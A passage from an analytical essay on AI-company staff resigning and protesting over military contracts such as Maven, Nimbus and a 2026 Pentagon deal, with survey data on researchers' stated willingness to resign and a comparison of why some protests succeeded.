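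He left, and published his account in July. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer wrote that Google's management had lost its moral compass and called the decision to leave "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October. She had already spent months trying to persuade colleagues. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. Breese reported that when she posted news articles about the project in internal channels, someone at the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide". Her criticism helped loosen Google's ban on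 disparaging the company but did not change either military contract.

In August Dean also left Google, after nearly three decades. Turner wrote that Dean was honouring a public pledge from 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that nothing public linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Dean took three colleagues with him to form a startup. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4 per cent amid wider worries about its position in AI, which suggests how much leverage a few people may have had. None of them is known to have used that leverage to stop the contract.

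Google did stop bidding for a military drone contract that year, which Turner took as a sign that its internal ethics review can still block a project. The review may have been more effective in this case because a drone contract has an obvious military purpose. A contract for "any lawful use" gives reviewers no particular use to judge.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They addressed a government instead of their employers, and they did not ask to leave a project or try to end a contract.

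Some employers agreed with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. AI Futures Project forecasters estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It is unclear how much the letter influenced Amodei, who had reasons of his own. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI.

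### What researchers said they would do

The best survey on the subject was done just after Maven. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least some of the questions. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. Respondents supported Google's decision to leave Maven by 59 per cent to 9.

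The team then asked opponents of each kind of work what they would do if their own organisation took it on. For lethal autonomous weapons, 42 per cent of opponents, or 31 per cent of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to. A quarter of all respondents would speak out in the media or online. The most common of these responses was to avoid the work themselves, which the right to withdraw would protect. Three-quarters of opponents, or about 55 per cent of all respondents, said they would do this.

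Staff action since then looks modest by comparison. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, when Alphabet had some 85,000 employees, and only a few are known to have resigned over the classified contract. The 4,000 signatures in 2018 represented nearly 5 per cent of the workforce, while the roughly 1,000 signatures in 2026 represented about half a per cent of a workforce more than twice as large.

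The researchers may still have meant what they said. The survey was about weapons that select and kill targets without human control. Maven analysed video, and Google's 2026 contract discourages fully autonomous weapons without banning them, so many people could decide that neither was the kind of work they had objected to. The 31 per cent also includes people who would only threaten to resign, and a private threat rarely becomes public. The respondents were more likely to work at universities than the researchers who didn't reply. They were also answering a hypothetical question, and risked nothing until they had to make the choice.

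*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a small British study from 2019, which suggested that 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. If that is even roughly right, many people resign over such concerns without telling the press, and counting only public resignations greatly underestimates the total. More recent surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered forecasts and risks. None is widely known to have repeated the question about resigning, so the 2019 figures are weak evidence about the much larger workforce of 2026.

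### Why some protests had more effect

| Case | Contract value | What the company did | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | $9 million, by Google's account | Did not renew | Others took it over, and it grew |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | $479 million | Kept the contract | Anduril took over in 2025 |
| Google, Nimbus, 2021–2026 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Kept the contract and dismissed about fifty people | Continues |
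| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Not public | Cut some services and dismissed several protesters | The unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Not public | Agreed to renegotiate parts | Continues |
| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | Not public | Signed | Continues |

Google gave up a contract that was tiny for a company of its size, and companies generally kept their large ones. JEDI is a partial exception, but Google might not have won it anyway. The money at stake has grown. In These Times cites an estimate that the five largest contracts American military and intelligence agencies gave to big technology companies between 2019 and 2022 were worth more than $62 billion.

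Belfield attributed the staff's success in 2018 to the scarcity of AI researchers and their strong shared culture. Demis Hassabis had made a similar point in 2019: "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet." Belfield also wrote that staff could lose influence if more people trained in AI, or if the work shifted from research to routine implementation, which needs fewer rare skills. Both have happened to some extent. Former employee Laura Nolan told Fortune that organising also became harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest.

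Only a few people are still hard to replace, as Turner saw, and a coalition that small is fragile. Turner pointed out that a company could offer the more senior ones a $15 million retention bonus, and that once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything.

Publicity matters most to companies that sell to the public. Belfield noted that Google is more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. OpenAI renegotiated after ChatGPT users left, while Google's deal two months later drew much less attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan this was disappointing because the terms of Google's contract looked weaker.

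Competition between suppliers lets the customer go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did after Maven and as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. It also gives a company the excuse that others have signed, which was more plausible for Google in 2026 than in 2018.

The government's behaviour may be the largest difference between the two Google protests. When Google left Maven in 2018, it lost a small contract and some goodwill. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing, and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Turner quotes Judge Lin, who heard Anthropic's case, as calling this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Even if it is illegal, the threat of such retaliation can frighten a company negotiating its own contract.

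These explanations fit the cases, but half a dozen cases are too few to tell which matters most. In 2018 the contract was small, researchers were scarce, press attention was intense and the government did not retaliate, all at the same time. The cases are also not independent, because Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon all learned from Maven, and Google appears in half of the table. Companies rarely give their real reasons, and they may make concessions before a protest becomes public. The sample also leaves out projects that managers never proposed because they expected staff to object, and deterring such proposals could be the most important effect.

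The cases are also limited evidence about a right to refuse. Nearly all of the protesters wanted to change the company's decision, and several broke company rules or occupied offices. A person who simply asked for other work would have caused the company less trouble and might have had a better reception. The nine engineers who declined to build the air gap came closest to testing this, and managers gave way, at least for a time.

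### Whether anyone cited UNESCO

No AI company employee is widely known to have cited the 2017 Recommendation or General Comment 25 in any of these disputes. The Maven letter appealed to Google's reputation and its motto, "Don't Be Evil". Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China, called himself a conscientious objector in a 2019 New York Times article, but that term comes from military service.

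Liguori came closer to using a UN text when she wrote in a letter to her team that the company was "officially recognized and listed" as complicit in genocide. She was probably referring to a June 2025 report by Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, which named Alphabet among companies that profited from Israel's actions. The report is about companies' conduct and gives employees no right to leave a project.

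On 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Turner was at an AI safety conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. He asked several of the field's best-known scientists for a public statement supporting Anthropic. By his account, the organisers promised a vote of their members but never held it. He does not mention that UNESCO's member states had recognised a researcher's right to withdraw.

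Turner instead relied on the 2018 pledge, organised by a non-profit group, in which Dean, Hassabis and many others promised not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge had no more legal force than the Recommendation. But Dean had signed it himself, so Turner could ask him to keep his word, which he could not have done with a text adopted by governments.
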